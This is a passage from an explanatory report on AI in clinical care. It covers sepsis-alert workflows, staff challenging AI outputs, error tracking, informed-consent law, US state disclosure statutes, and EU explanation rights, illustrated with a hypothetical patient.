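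The model calculated a risk score every hour for each patient in the emergency department. If the score exceeded 60%, or the patient already met the criteria for sepsis, a nurse phoned the senior emergency doctor. The nurse could not diagnose or treat sepsis, and could not mark a patient as cleared or in treatment before speaking with the doctor. Only 20% of patients above the 60% threshold were expected to develop sepsis, so most calls about high scores would be false alarms.

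The developers did not deliberately try to explain the scores. They argued that experts themselves disagree about what counts as sepsis, and that treatment is standardised whatever the cause. They concluded that clinical decisions need explanations but a model's outputs do not, and that connecting those outputs to decisions takes considerable work.

The nurses did much of that work. They began reading the patient's chart before each call, which the designers had not planned. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. In a typical call, one nurse said, she names the patient and the risk level, mentions his cough and the tests and antibiotics already ordered, and asks whether the doctor suspects sepsis. The doctor hears the output with evidence from the chart and has to give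 a view. Elish and Watkins add in *Repairing Innovation* that nurses had to manage professional hierarchies and other people's feelings to get the message across, and that such work often goes unseen.

The calls also had weaknesses. Doctors sometimes asked why a score was high, and the nurses could not tell them because the system gave no reasons. One doctor complained that whenever he ordered blood cultures, a test for infection, a call followed an hour later. If his orders triggered the calls, the alerts partly repeated his own suspicion, and nurses could have helped him discount them by mentioning that they followed his orders. Some nurses waited for more results before calling, which shortened the early warning. Another doctor recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call.

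The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, reports that the hospital has doubled its compliance with a three-hour sepsis treatment standard since the launch in November 2018. This is the developer's own before-and-after comparison. The calls may have worked mainly as reminders, since Duke's clinicians had told the designers that most failures came from not following up on sepsis rather than not detecting it. The interviews don't resolve this either, because they covered only 15 people, four of whom had helped develop the programme. Sepsis Watch shows that nurses can relay AI outputs to a busy department, but neither source gives the number of wrong alerts that the nurses or doctors caught.

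In a different arrangement, nurses decide which alerts to pass on to a doctor. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that nurses passed on about 55% of alerts, and that patients whose alerts were passed on were more likely to receive antibiotics in time. This may be because the nurses passed on the clearest cases. Filtering spares doctors many interruptions, but if a nurse wrongly dismisses an alert, the doctor won't know to correct the mistake.

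### When staff challenge the AI

The Associated Press article *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (March 2025) describes a case much like Mrs Adler's. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, received a sepsis flag for a new patient, and the hospital's protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. Hart found that the patient was on dialysis and could not safely handle so much fluid. He told the supervising nurse, who instructed him to follow the protocol. A doctor nearby intervened, and the patient received a slow infusion instead.

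This is one nurse's account in a news report. Hart had the right information and raised it, but the first colleague he told did not act. The patient's safety therefore depended on a doctor being within earshot.

A correction can also fail because no one makes a final check. Fortune reported in July 2025 that an AI-generated summary had wrongly listed diabetes and suspected heart disease for a London patient, who was invited to diabetic eye screening as a result. According to the practice, a staff member had spotted the mistake but was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one.

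Older experiments suggest how hard it is to challenge someone of higher rank. For *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), Hofling and colleagues had an unknown doctor phone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one began to comply. When Rank and Jacobson ran a similar test in 1977 with a familiar drug and let nurses consult colleagues, only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. Knowing the drug and being able to consult colleagues may both have helped, although nursing had also changed by then. Neither experiment involved AI, so they can only suggest what might help staff challenge it.

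AI could make speaking up harder by giving the more senior person a number to support their argument. A junior intensive-care doctor told Rahman and colleagues that such tools become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white more than a colleague's intuition. A nurse at Duke, who had the number herself, told Sandhu and colleagues that she still did not argue if a doctor was not worried about sepsis, since the doctor had seen the patient and she had only a computer screen. That is often a good reason to defer, but a doctor who wrongly dismisses a correct alert may then face no further challenge.

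Hospitals can reduce the courage it takes to challenge a decision. A nurse who reports "she's on dialysis" gives the supervisor a fact to check, whereas "I don't like this" may lead to a dispute settled by rank. When an AI output triggers a protocol, any member of staff should be able to pause a treatment they think is harmful while a named doctor reviews it. The review needs a time limit because staff can be wrong too, and a patient who does have sepsis should not wait too long for treatment. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, clinicians often rejected advice that an expert panel considered sound.

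### Counting reversals and reporting errors

A hospital can find out whether its staff are catching AI errors by recording the clinician's first view, the AI's output and the final decision for each case. Once the correct diagnosis is known, a reviewer can sort the disagreements. The table uses invented figures for 60 cases in which either the clinician or the AI was right at first, but not both.

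| First view | AI output | Final decision | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 26 | Good reversal |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 14 | Good advice rejected |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Bad reversal |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 12 | AI error rejected |

The doctors made 26 good reversals and 8 bad ones, so the AI improved their results by 18 cases. RAIR is 26 of 40, or 65%, and RSR is 12 of 20, or 60%. Without a record of the doctors' first views, the hospital could not tell the eight patients whose doctors were misled by the AI from those whose doctors would have been wrong anyway. But with only 20 cases of wrong advice, the 95% confidence interval for RSR is about 39% to 78%, so a small hospital may need to collect data for a year before comparing wards.

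The count misses errors that the doctor and the AI both make, because nobody reverses those decisions, so someone also has to review a random sample of cases in which they agreed. The reviewer should not rely on the discharge diagnosis, which may be a copy of the AI's label. The hospital also needs to record anyone who changed the decision later, such as a nurse who stops the fluids, or the figures will leave them out.

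Incident reports can show how an error got through. Under FDA rules, US hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have helped to cause, but not errors that staff caught in time. A hospital that wants to learn from the caught errors has to collect reports of them itself. A useful report includes the AI's output, the software version, the data the AI used and the clue that revealed the error. For Mrs Adler, the clue would be "patient described a penicillin reaction that the drafted note omitted", which shows other staff where to look.

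Staff need to hear what happened to their reports. At Duke, a committee met every month to discuss individual failures to diagnose or treat sepsis, and the team presented the model's successes and failures at clinical meetings. The model's information sheet advised hospitals to stop using the model if staff raised concerns about how it was being used. Several doctors asked Sandhu and colleagues for feedback on patients the system had caught but the doctors had missed. That feedback would help doctors learn when to accept an alert, but they also need to see cases the system got wrong to learn when to doubt one.

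### Workload and legal exposure

Explaining decisions to colleagues takes time. In interviews, emergency doctors at Duke described every call as an interruption. One said the senior doctor then had to find the junior doctor and bedside nurse to pass the message on. During the pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and another 7 were at high risk, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring calls about patients whose doctors had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

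Reserving the fuller version for some patients also makes sense in handovers. If it adds 40 seconds per patient, using it for all 20 patients on a ward adds more than 13 minutes. Using it only for the four whose treatment depends on an unconfirmed AI output and could harm them adds less than three. For the rest, the words "software reading, unconfirmed" may be enough. The software can record its output automatically, so the clinician only has to add the human part.

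The legal objection is harder to answer. When Sepsis Watch began, some emergency doctors worried that families could sue them for not treating a patient who then developed sepsis. A record could look damaging in court if it showed that a doctor first wrote "heart failure" and then accepted the software's "pneumonia", or that a doctor rejected advice that proved correct. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues found that mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had flagged it.

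Such worries might also explain why participants in Geneva rejected a proposal to record AI's involvement in the prescription or care plan, even though they wanted to know when AI was in use. Bjelogrlic and colleagues do not report the participants' reason.

Leaving the AI's recommendation out of the note offers limited legal protection, because the software may have stored it anyway. A lawyer could then show what the system recommended, while the doctor would have no record of why they disagreed. Hospitals can reduce this risk by keeping the clinical reasons in the note and the counts of good and bad reversals in a separate safety system. US federal law bars some information that hospitals collect for patient safety organisations from use in lawsuits, but it does not protect the medical record. Before asking staff to record their first views, hospitals should tell them which entries a court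 could see.

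## What informed consent requires clinicians to say about AI

Mrs Adler is able to decide for herself, so the emergency doctor needs her agreement before starting the antibiotics and fluids. She will probably agree if the doctor tells her she has pneumonia, but she might ask to wait if she knew that the diagnosis came from software and no radiologist had seen the X-ray. Whether the doctor has to tell her this depends mainly on the law of informed consent, which courts developed for operations and drugs long before hospitals used AI.

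### The elements of consent and the test of materiality

Informed consent is a patient's voluntary permission for a medical act, given with an understanding of what it involves. According to *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, the patient must receive understandable information about the nature and risks of a procedure and be free from undue interference in deciding. The patient also needs capacity, the ability to understand and weigh that information. Doctors can generally treat a patient who is in immediate danger and cannot decide, but that exception does not cover Mrs Adler.

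Clinicians have to disclose only material facts, which are those that would matter to the patient's decision, such as the risks of the treatment and of the reasonable alternatives. Courts disagree about whose view determines what is material.

In Canterbury v Spence (1972), a surgeon had operated on a 19-year-old's back without mentioning a roughly 1% risk of paralysis, and the patient became paralysed. A US federal appeals court held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance to" it when deciding about the treatment (quoted in Gerke and Simon, 2025, *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences*).

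The UK Supreme Court's test for disclosure in Montgomery v Lanarkshire (2015) also considers the particular patient. A doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would find it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this patient would. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and her obstetrician did not tell her about the 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. They got stuck, and her son was left severely disabled.

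Other courts defer to professional custom. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* notes that the standard in some US jurisdictions is still what a reasonable physician would disclose in similar circumstances.

Mrs Adler's doctor could have different duties under these tests. Under the custom test, the doctor has no duty to mention image software if local doctors never mention it to patients. Under Canterbury, the duty depends on whether an ordinary patient would care about the risk of a misread X-ray. Under Montgomery, the doctor might also have to mention the software if Mrs Adler had said that a computer error once delayed her husband's cancer diagnosis.

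The doctrine of informed consent fits AI poorly for two reasons. First, its tests concern the risks of a treatment, and a patient's dislike of computers is not in itself a risk. Second, a US patient who sues usually has to prove that the missing information would have changed a reasonable patient's decision and that the undisclosed risk caused harm. If nearly everyone with suspected pneumonia would have accepted antibiotics anyway, a claim about undisclosed software will fail even if the doctor should have mentioned the software.

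### Four things a patient might be owed

People who argue about whether clinicians must tell patients about AI often mean different things. They might mean telling patients that AI was used, explaining its role and risks, explaining the decision in the patient's own case, or letting the patient refuse the AI or have a person review its output.

| What the patient is owed | What the doctor could tell Mrs Adler | What she could do with it |
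|---|---|---|
| Notice | "Software helped me read your X-ray." | Ask what it found |
| Role and risks | "It looks for pneumonia, but it can mistake fluid for infection. No radiologist has checked it yet." | Ask for a radiologist's reading |
| Explanation of this decision | "It marked a patch in your right lung. I'm treating an infection because your X-ray and blood test both point that way." | Mention that she has been sleeping upright in a chair, a common sign of heart failure |
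| Refusal or human review | "You can wait for a heart scan before having the fluids." | Delay a treatment that could harm her |

Notice takes the least time, but it could expose the error only if Mrs Adler asked a good question. The explanation gives her something to compare with what she knows about her own body.

A right to refuse is harder to define. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* argues that patients have strong claims over what happens to their bodies and health information, but less clearly established claims over the tools a clinician uses to think. On this view, an objection carries more weight if it protects a definite interest, as when a patient doesn't want an outside company to hold their data or doubts that the model was tested on people like them. Mrs Adler can refuse the fluids for any reason, but it is less clear that she can forbid her doctor to look at the software's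 label, and the doctor can't forget the label if they have already seen it.

### How much doctors should disclose

One argument against requiring doctors to mention AI is that they already leave out other things that inform their decisions. Patients rarely hear which textbook or colleague a doctor consulted. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) gives further examples, including software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs). These tools affect treatment, but doctors seldom mention them to patients. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus-group study, one participant asked whether surgeons should also need permission for the type of suture they use.

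Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, concluded in 2020 that US doctors will generally not be liable for failing to mention AI that helped them form a recommendation. He thought courts might make exceptions if the patient asks, if the AI is unusually opaque or has an outsized role in the decision, or if the hospital uses it to save money rather than to improve care. Gerke and Simon agree about the general rule. This is still a prediction, because courts have decided few relevant cases, as Gerke acknowledges in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025).

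*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* disputes the comparison with older aids. It argues that AI tools are harder to explain, have less consistent proof of benefit, tend to prompt an action rather than supply information, and usually appear without the clinician asking for them. The last two differences are the most persuasive. A doctor who looks something up has a question in mind and can judge the answer, whereas "pneumonia, 87%" may arrive before the doctor has formed a view. But some older aids, such as ECG readers, also appear unasked, so this difference is partly a reason to tell patients about those aids too.

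Stanford Health Policy's article cites surveys in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be told about its use in their care. But people might want to know about the AI and still make the same decision, such as accepting an antibiotic, in which case the law may not treat the use of AI as material.

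#### Risk and the patient's ability to act

Mello, Char and Xu proposed in 2025 that disclosure should depend on how great the risk of physical harm is and whether the patient has a meaningful opportunity to act on the information, according to Mello's slides, *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*. The risk depends on the tool, how likely its errors are to reach patients, and how severe the harm could be. Patients can act by opting out or by changing their behaviour to protect their interests. Depending on these two factors, the hospital would ask for consent, tell the patient, or do neither.

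The proposal avoids giving patients too many notices about software they have no control over. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* reports that Mello and colleagues consider disclosing every tool impractical and likely to overwhelm patients and erode trust. Even when they see no need to tell individual patients about a tool, they want hospitals to be open about their use of AI and to involve patients in governing it.

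Its weak point is the estimate of how many errors will reach patients, because a hospital could easily assume that its doctors catch most errors and classify a tool as low-risk. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. A hospital should therefore measure how often its own staff catch errors before using their review as a reason not to tell patients about the tool.

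#### A right to notice and explanation

Hurley and colleagues start from the White House's non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which stated that people should know when an automated system is in use and how it affects them. They propose three functions for a right to this information in health care: telling patients about their care, educating them and building trust, and meeting the standards for informed consent. Only the third depends on whether the information is material to the patient's decision, so a patient could be owed notice even when it would not change that decision.

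The best argument for this position is that patients cannot ask about something they do not know exists. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* makes this point in its discussion of honesty, although it otherwise maintains that AI requires no new kind of consent. A patient may strongly object to AI but never think to ask about it, and the doctor may have no reason to suspect the objection. Cohen's possible exception for patients who ask therefore does little to help someone like Mrs Adler, who does not know that software read her X-ray.

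The right to an explanation is much less definite. Hurley told the journalist Kusterbeck that clinicians may be obliged to explain treatment, but nobody has determined how far this obligation extends to AI's role in it. A doctor can explain why they accepted the software's label but often cannot explain why the software produced it, as the earlier discussion of heat maps showed.

#### Consent when AI decides or changes the plan

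Rose and colleagues recommend a formal consent process, not just notice, when an AI tool makes decisions without a human or would change the treatment plan significantly. They also consider how much clinical risk the tool adds. In an interview with Kusterbeck, Rose said that a tool that only gives clinicians useful information is much like the decision support they already use.

This rule concentrates effort on the decisions that AI influences most. But to follow it, a doctor has to know whether the AI changed the plan, and a doctor who saw its output first often can't tell. Mrs Adler's doctor may sincerely believe they would have diagnosed pneumonia anyway. The rule would be workable if doctors recorded their own plan before seeing the AI's output, because the hospital could then compare that plan with the final one.

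### Four positions tested on three tools

The table applies each position to an ECG reader, a cancer-treatment recommendation and an ambient scribe. It lists two versions of the ECG reader because they raise different problems. Most entries are inferences from the general arguments, but Mello, Char and Xu provide a sample consent form for a scribe.

| Position | ECG software labels a visible rhythm | ECG software predicts a future rhythm problem | AI changes the cancer treatment | Ambient scribe |
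|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing doctrine | No duty | Disclose how uncertain the prediction is | Disclose the risks of both treatments, and perhaps the AI's role | No duty under consent doctrine |
| Risk and ability to act | Probably neither tell nor ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Notice and explanation | Tell | Tell and explain | Tell and explain | Tell |
| Consent if AI decides or changes the plan | Probably neither | Ask | Ask | Probably neither |

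#### The ECG reader

An ordinary ECG reader prints a label such as "atrial fibrillation" above a tracing that the doctor can check. Telling every patient about the reader would take time and give them little to act on.

In *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*, Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues would require explicit consent when software examines a normal heart tracing and predicts that the patient will later develop atrial fibrillation. They argue that the doctor, who has never seen the irregular rhythm, cannot verify the prediction. Yet it could lead to lifelong treatment with blood thinners, which increase the risk of bleeding. They slightly overstate the difficulty of checking, since the patient could wear a heart monitor for a few weeks. A normal result, however, would not rule out a later problem.

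Suppose the software flags 100 patients, 25 of whom would have developed atrial fibrillation, and all 100 take a drug that causes serious bleeding in 2% of users each year. The other 75 can expect about 1.5 serious bleeds a year between them, with no chance of the intended benefit. A doctor who mentions only the 2% leaves out that the prediction is wrong three times in four. Almost any patient would want to know that, so the Canterbury test should already require doctors to disclose it. The patient's decision depends on how reliable the prediction is, which the doctor could explain without saying that AI made it.

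#### The cancer-treatment recommendation

Suppose an oncologist prefers one chemotherapy, and an AI recommends another that is more likely to shrink the tumour but has worse side effects. Shaw and colleagues believe a discussion of this choice has to include the AI's role, because rational people can disagree about how to balance length and quality of life. The patient also needs to know that the oncologist first preferred a different treatment. If they hear only the final recommendation, they may think the oncologist and the AI agreed from the start.

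Under English and Scottish law, doctors need only discuss alternative treatments that they consider reasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion would support that judgement (McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board, UK Supreme Court, 2023). An oncologist who considers a treatment recommended by an AI unreasonable may therefore not have to mention it to the patient, even if the AI is right.

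The positions differ most when the AI agrees with the oncologist. Because the plan has not changed, Rose and colleagues might not require the oncologist to tell the patient anything, while Hurley and colleagues' right to notice would still apply. Notice could mislead the patient, because the AI may only be repeating the oncologist's suggestion, as some models did in Lopez and colleagues' study. The oncologist should mention the agreement as support only if the AI reached its answer without seeing the oncologist's.

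Doctors may also have to mention that they are not using AI, if that is material to the patient's decision. Shaw and colleagues suggest that patients should perhaps be told when a hospital doesn't use AI that could provide better care. For example, a woman choosing where to have breast screening might reasonably want to know that Sweden's MASAI trial found a higher cancer detection rate with AI.

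#### The ambient scribe

Gerke and Simon conclude that consent doctrine probably does not require doctors to tell patients they use an AI scribe. They reason that the doctrine usually covers procedures and treatments, and that current scribes play no part in the doctor's decisions. The second reason is weaker for scribes that also suggest diagnoses. Even a scribe that only drafts notes can affect treatment. In Mrs Adler's case, the scribe omits her penicillin reaction, and the LLM assistant then recommends a penicillin.

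Gerke and Simon point out that federal and state wiretapping laws can still require a patient's consent to recording, and that the consent has to cover what happens to the recording. They describe a US chiropractor whose patients had signed forms allowing him to record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in selling long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the Federal Wiretap Act.

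Gerke and Simon also discuss a hypothetical patient, XY, who declines the scribe on a form because XY wants to ask about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms without leaving an audio record. The form promises that refusal will not affect care. At the visit, an assistant remarks that "most patients consent", and the doctor says that they rely on the technology and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY gives in, and when the doctor later asks whether XY has any other questions, XY says no.

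XY's consent was hardly voluntary, and the pressure also kept information from the doctor. XY suspected that the drugs were causing new symptoms but wasn't willing to say so in front of the scribe, so the doctor will now try to explain any such symptoms without knowing about the drugs.

To prevent this, Gerke and Simon recommend that clinics prepare an alternative for patients who refuse. They also suggest showing patients a short video about the scribe's benefits and risks, having staff who can answer questions, and giving patients access to the finished note. Mello's list of what to disclose fits a scribe well: that the tool is in use, what it does, how it works, what the clinician does, why the organisation believes the tool improves care, how the organisation monitors its performance, and what choice the patient has. A receptionist could cover the essentials in half a minute: "The doctor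 would like to use software that records your visit and drafts the note. The doctor checks the note, but it can contain mistakes. If you'd rather not be recorded, the doctor will type the note."

### Disclosure laws in Texas and California

Two Texas laws require notice to patients. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommending a diagnosis or course of treatment based on the patient's record. Practitioners who do so must tell their patients, and must review all records created with AI according to the Texas Medical Board's standards. The review is more likely than the notice to reveal an error such as a missing penicillin allergy.

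The statute does not specify when or how the practitioner should disclose the use of AI, or what to tell the patient about the tool's accuracy. It also does not define AI, so it is open to dispute whether the law covers an older ECG reader that follows fixed rules. Civil penalties can reach $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one.

The second law is the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), which passed as H.B. 149 and took effect on 1 January 2026. If a provider uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment", the provider must disclose this to the patient or their representative by the date the service begins. In an emergency, the provider can do so as soon as reasonably possible afterwards. The disclosure must be clear and in plain language, but it can be given through a link to a web page.

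The law's wording leaves its scope uncertain. It covers any AI used in relation to care, but the required disclosure is that a person is "interacting with" an AI system, and Mrs Adler never interacts with the software that reads her X-ray. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty as applying where a patient interacts with AI, which is the narrower reading. The distinction matters less for diagnosis, because S.B. 1188 covers that separately.

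Patients cannot sue under H.B. 149. Only the state attorney general can bring a case, after giving the provider 60 days to correct the violation. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the provider could have corrected and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) regulates messages rather than diagnosis. When a health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce communications about a patient's clinical information, each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for contacting a person. Neither is required if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

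The exemption gives clinics a reason to check what they send, but it depends on the reviewer catching the mistakes. If a nurse approves an AI-drafted message that misstates Mrs Adler's blood results, she receives it with no sign that AI was involved. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) quotes the author of another bill, AB 1979, who cited the trial by Jabbour and colleagues to argue that human review is not a complete safeguard.

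The same analysis confirms that California's Medical Practice Act does not require doctors to tell patients that they use AI. Neither that act nor AB 3030 therefore requires notice of an image reader like Mrs Adler's. AB 1979, which was still pending in August 2026, would protect clinicians' independent judgement. Under a second bill, AB 2575, staff rather than patients would receive written information about AI tools, according to an earlier analysis by the Medical Board of California.

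### Patients' rights under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. To make such a decision with health data, a hospital needs suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 15 lets the patient ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

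The EU's Court of Justice explained what that phrase requires in the Dun and Bradstreet Austria case, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every computing step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that the company could tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

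The court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation. If a hospital let a sepsis score start treatment automatically, the hospital could tell Mrs Adler that treatment starts at a risk of 20%, and that her risk was 26% but would have been 12% with a normal lactate result. This would explain the logic clearly and satisfy the ruling, but it would not tell her that heart failure can also raise lactate, so she could still not learn that the score was misleading.

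Most patients will not get even that, because a doctor usually makes the final decision. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, calls this a paradox because human oversight is meant to protect patients but may weaken their legal claim to an explanation. The claim is formally weakest when a doctor signs off on every output, even if that doctor never disagrees with the AI.

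The earlier SCHUFA ruling, from December 2023, may help some of these patients. The court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. A patient could argue that a doctor who almost always follows a score also draws strongly on it. It is uncertain whether courts will accept this argument for clinical decisions, and a hospital could answer that its doctors, unlike lenders, examine patients. Either side could use the record of good and bad reversals described earlier as evidence.

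Article 15 also lets patients request a copy of the personal data that a hospital holds about them, regardless of who made the decision. The copy should include any stored risk score. It might arrive weeks after treatment, but the score would show patients that software had assessed them.

### Does Article 86 cover medical devices?

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation, which applies even when the decision is not fully automated. The text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making* covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the procedure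 and the main elements of the decision.

This right probably does not cover Mrs Adler's X-ray, because it applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the act. The European Commission's *Article 86*, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, keeps this limit. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains that Annex III lists uses of AI that are high-risk in themselves, whereas medical devices are high-risk under Article 6(1) if they fall under one of the product laws in Annex I and need outside certification.

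Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* describes a Commission proposal of December 2025 that would have changed how the act treats these devices. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the political agreement of May 2026 kept them high-risk through Article 6(1) and Annex I. Their makers therefore have to meet the act's safety requirements, but that classification does not give patients the Article 86 right.

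The act gives patients a legal basis to seek explanations of some AI-driven medical recommendations, but it leaves out most diagnostic software, including image readers that are classed only as medical devices. These are among the tools patients are most likely to ask about. Ankolekar describes the act too broadly, as covering AI-driven medical recommendations in general.

Emergency triage is the borderline case because Annex III lists systems that rank emergency patients by urgency, and such a system can also be a medical device. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines recognise this overlap. A patient could reasonably argue that the system is still "listed in Annex III" whatever other rules it has to meet. A hospital could reply that it is high-risk as a device and so falls outside Article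 86. No court has settled the point. If the patient's argument is right, Article 86 would let Mrs Adler ask why the software placed her behind six other people in the queue, but not why it labelled her heart failure as pneumonia.

It is also unclear when Article 86 will take effect in practice. It is not among the duties for makers and hospitals that the EU postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the main rules for Annex III systems don't start until 2 December 2027. It may have little practical effect before then. Article 26 requires that people be told when a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them, but that requirement is also limited to Annex III systems and starts on the same date.

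Some patients already have a legal right to be told when AI is involved in their care. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 review, states that EU law has required disclosure since 2 August 2026 when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot that takes their history. It adds that Article 7 of Italy's Law 132/2025 requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care. An Italian hospital would therefore have to tell Mrs Adler about the image reader, but a hospital elsewhere in the EU might not have to.

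### What consent cannot do

A patient's consent does not make an AI tool more accurate. If an AI image reader mistakes fluid for pneumonia in 10 of every 100 patients with heart failure, it will still make those 10 mistakes after all 100 have signed a consent form. Fewer patients will receive the wrong treatment only if someone acts differently, for example by ordering a heart scan.

Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London make a broader version of this argument in an editorial. According to the Greenwall Foundation's summary, they argue that hospitals should first establish that a tool is safe, effective and fair, and only then decide which uses need a patient's consent. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* compares adopting AI with setting standards for buying equipment and keeping operating rooms sterile. Hospitals should consider patients' preferences when they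 set such standards, but nobody expects each patient to approve the sterilisation procedure. If the hospital asked Mrs Adler to accept the risks of an untested image reader, it would be giving her a decision that it should have made before installing the tool.

Disclosure is still useful once a tool is safe enough to use. Even a well-tested image reader will sometimes be wrong, and a patient who knows that nobody has confirmed its reading can ask for a second look. But the hospital cannot count such requests among its safety checks, because many patients will be too ill, too frightened or too polite to ask.

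Consent also does not transfer the duty to catch errors. The review of gynaecology and obstetrics describes consent as a process rather than a liability waiver. Courts have rejected explicit waivers too. In Tunkl v Regents of the University of California (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a form a patient had signed releasing a hospital from liability for negligence. If Mrs Adler agrees to an ambient scribe, her doctor still has to read the draft, and the hospital still has to find out how often the software leaves out an allergy.

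Gerke and Simon advise clinics to tell patients about their right to correct the record, but warn against making them feel responsible for catching errors. The doctor can follow both pieces of advice by asking directly, "I've written that you have no allergies. Is that right?" Mrs Adler can answer without knowing anything about AI, and the doctor is still responsible for asking.

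## Helping patients understand the decision and correct errors

Patients are well placed to catch errors about things they know first-hand, such as their past illnesses, the medicines they really take, which knee hurts and what happened during the visit. Mrs Adler, for example, can tell her doctor what penicillin did to her throat. Patients are also often the only source for symptoms that nobody asked about. They can rarely catch a misread scan directly, but they may know something that gives the doctor a reason to look at it again. Mrs Adler can't tell whether the patch on her X-ray is infection or fluid, but she can mention that she now sleeps upright in a chair.

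A patient who tells the doctor about her penicillin allergy while an ambient scribe is recording will assume that the allergy is in the note. She has no reason to mention it again unless someone shows her the note or reads it to her.

### What patients find in their notes

OpenNotes, the practice of letting patients read what clinicians write about them, began in the US as a research project in 2010. For *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (2020), Bell, Delbanco and colleagues surveyed patients at three health systems that had taken part from the start. They invited 136,815 patients in 2017, and 29,656 responded. Of those, 22,889 had read at least one note in the past year and answered the questions about mistakes.

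Of these readers, 4,830 (21.1%) reported finding a mistake other than a spelling error. Of those who did, 32.4% called the worst mistake somewhat serious and 9.9% called it very serious. Bell and colleagues could classify 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. The table shows the main types, and a description can count in more than one row.

| What the mistake concerned | Share of descriptions | What one patient reported |
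|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 27.5% | The note recorded lung cancer that the patient had never had |
| Medical history | 23.9% | A pianist came about hand pain, and the note recorded no hand pain |
| Medicines or allergies | 14.0% | A life-threatening allergy was missing before an operation |
| Tests, procedures or results | 8.4% | A summary gave two cancerous lymph nodes, and the full report gave three |
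| Physical examination | 6.7% | The note described examinations that had not taken place |
| Wrong patient | 6.5% | A doctor planned a medicine change from someone else's results |
| Side of the body | 3.4% | The note named the wrong eye for surgery |

The patient with the lymph nodes compared two documents, which the physician had not done, and the treatment plan changed. The comparison did not require reading a microscope slide. Patients can therefore catch some errors about tests if they receive the full report as well as the summary.

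Nobody checked the reported mistakes against the records, so some may have been disagreements rather than errors. A patient who denies having diabetes may not have heard about a recent blood test. Only about a fifth of those invited responded, and people who had found a mistake may have been more willing to respond. A smaller survey, *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, found that 26 of 210 patients (12.4%) identified errors. Neither figure shows what share of errors patients catch, because nobody knew how many they had missed.

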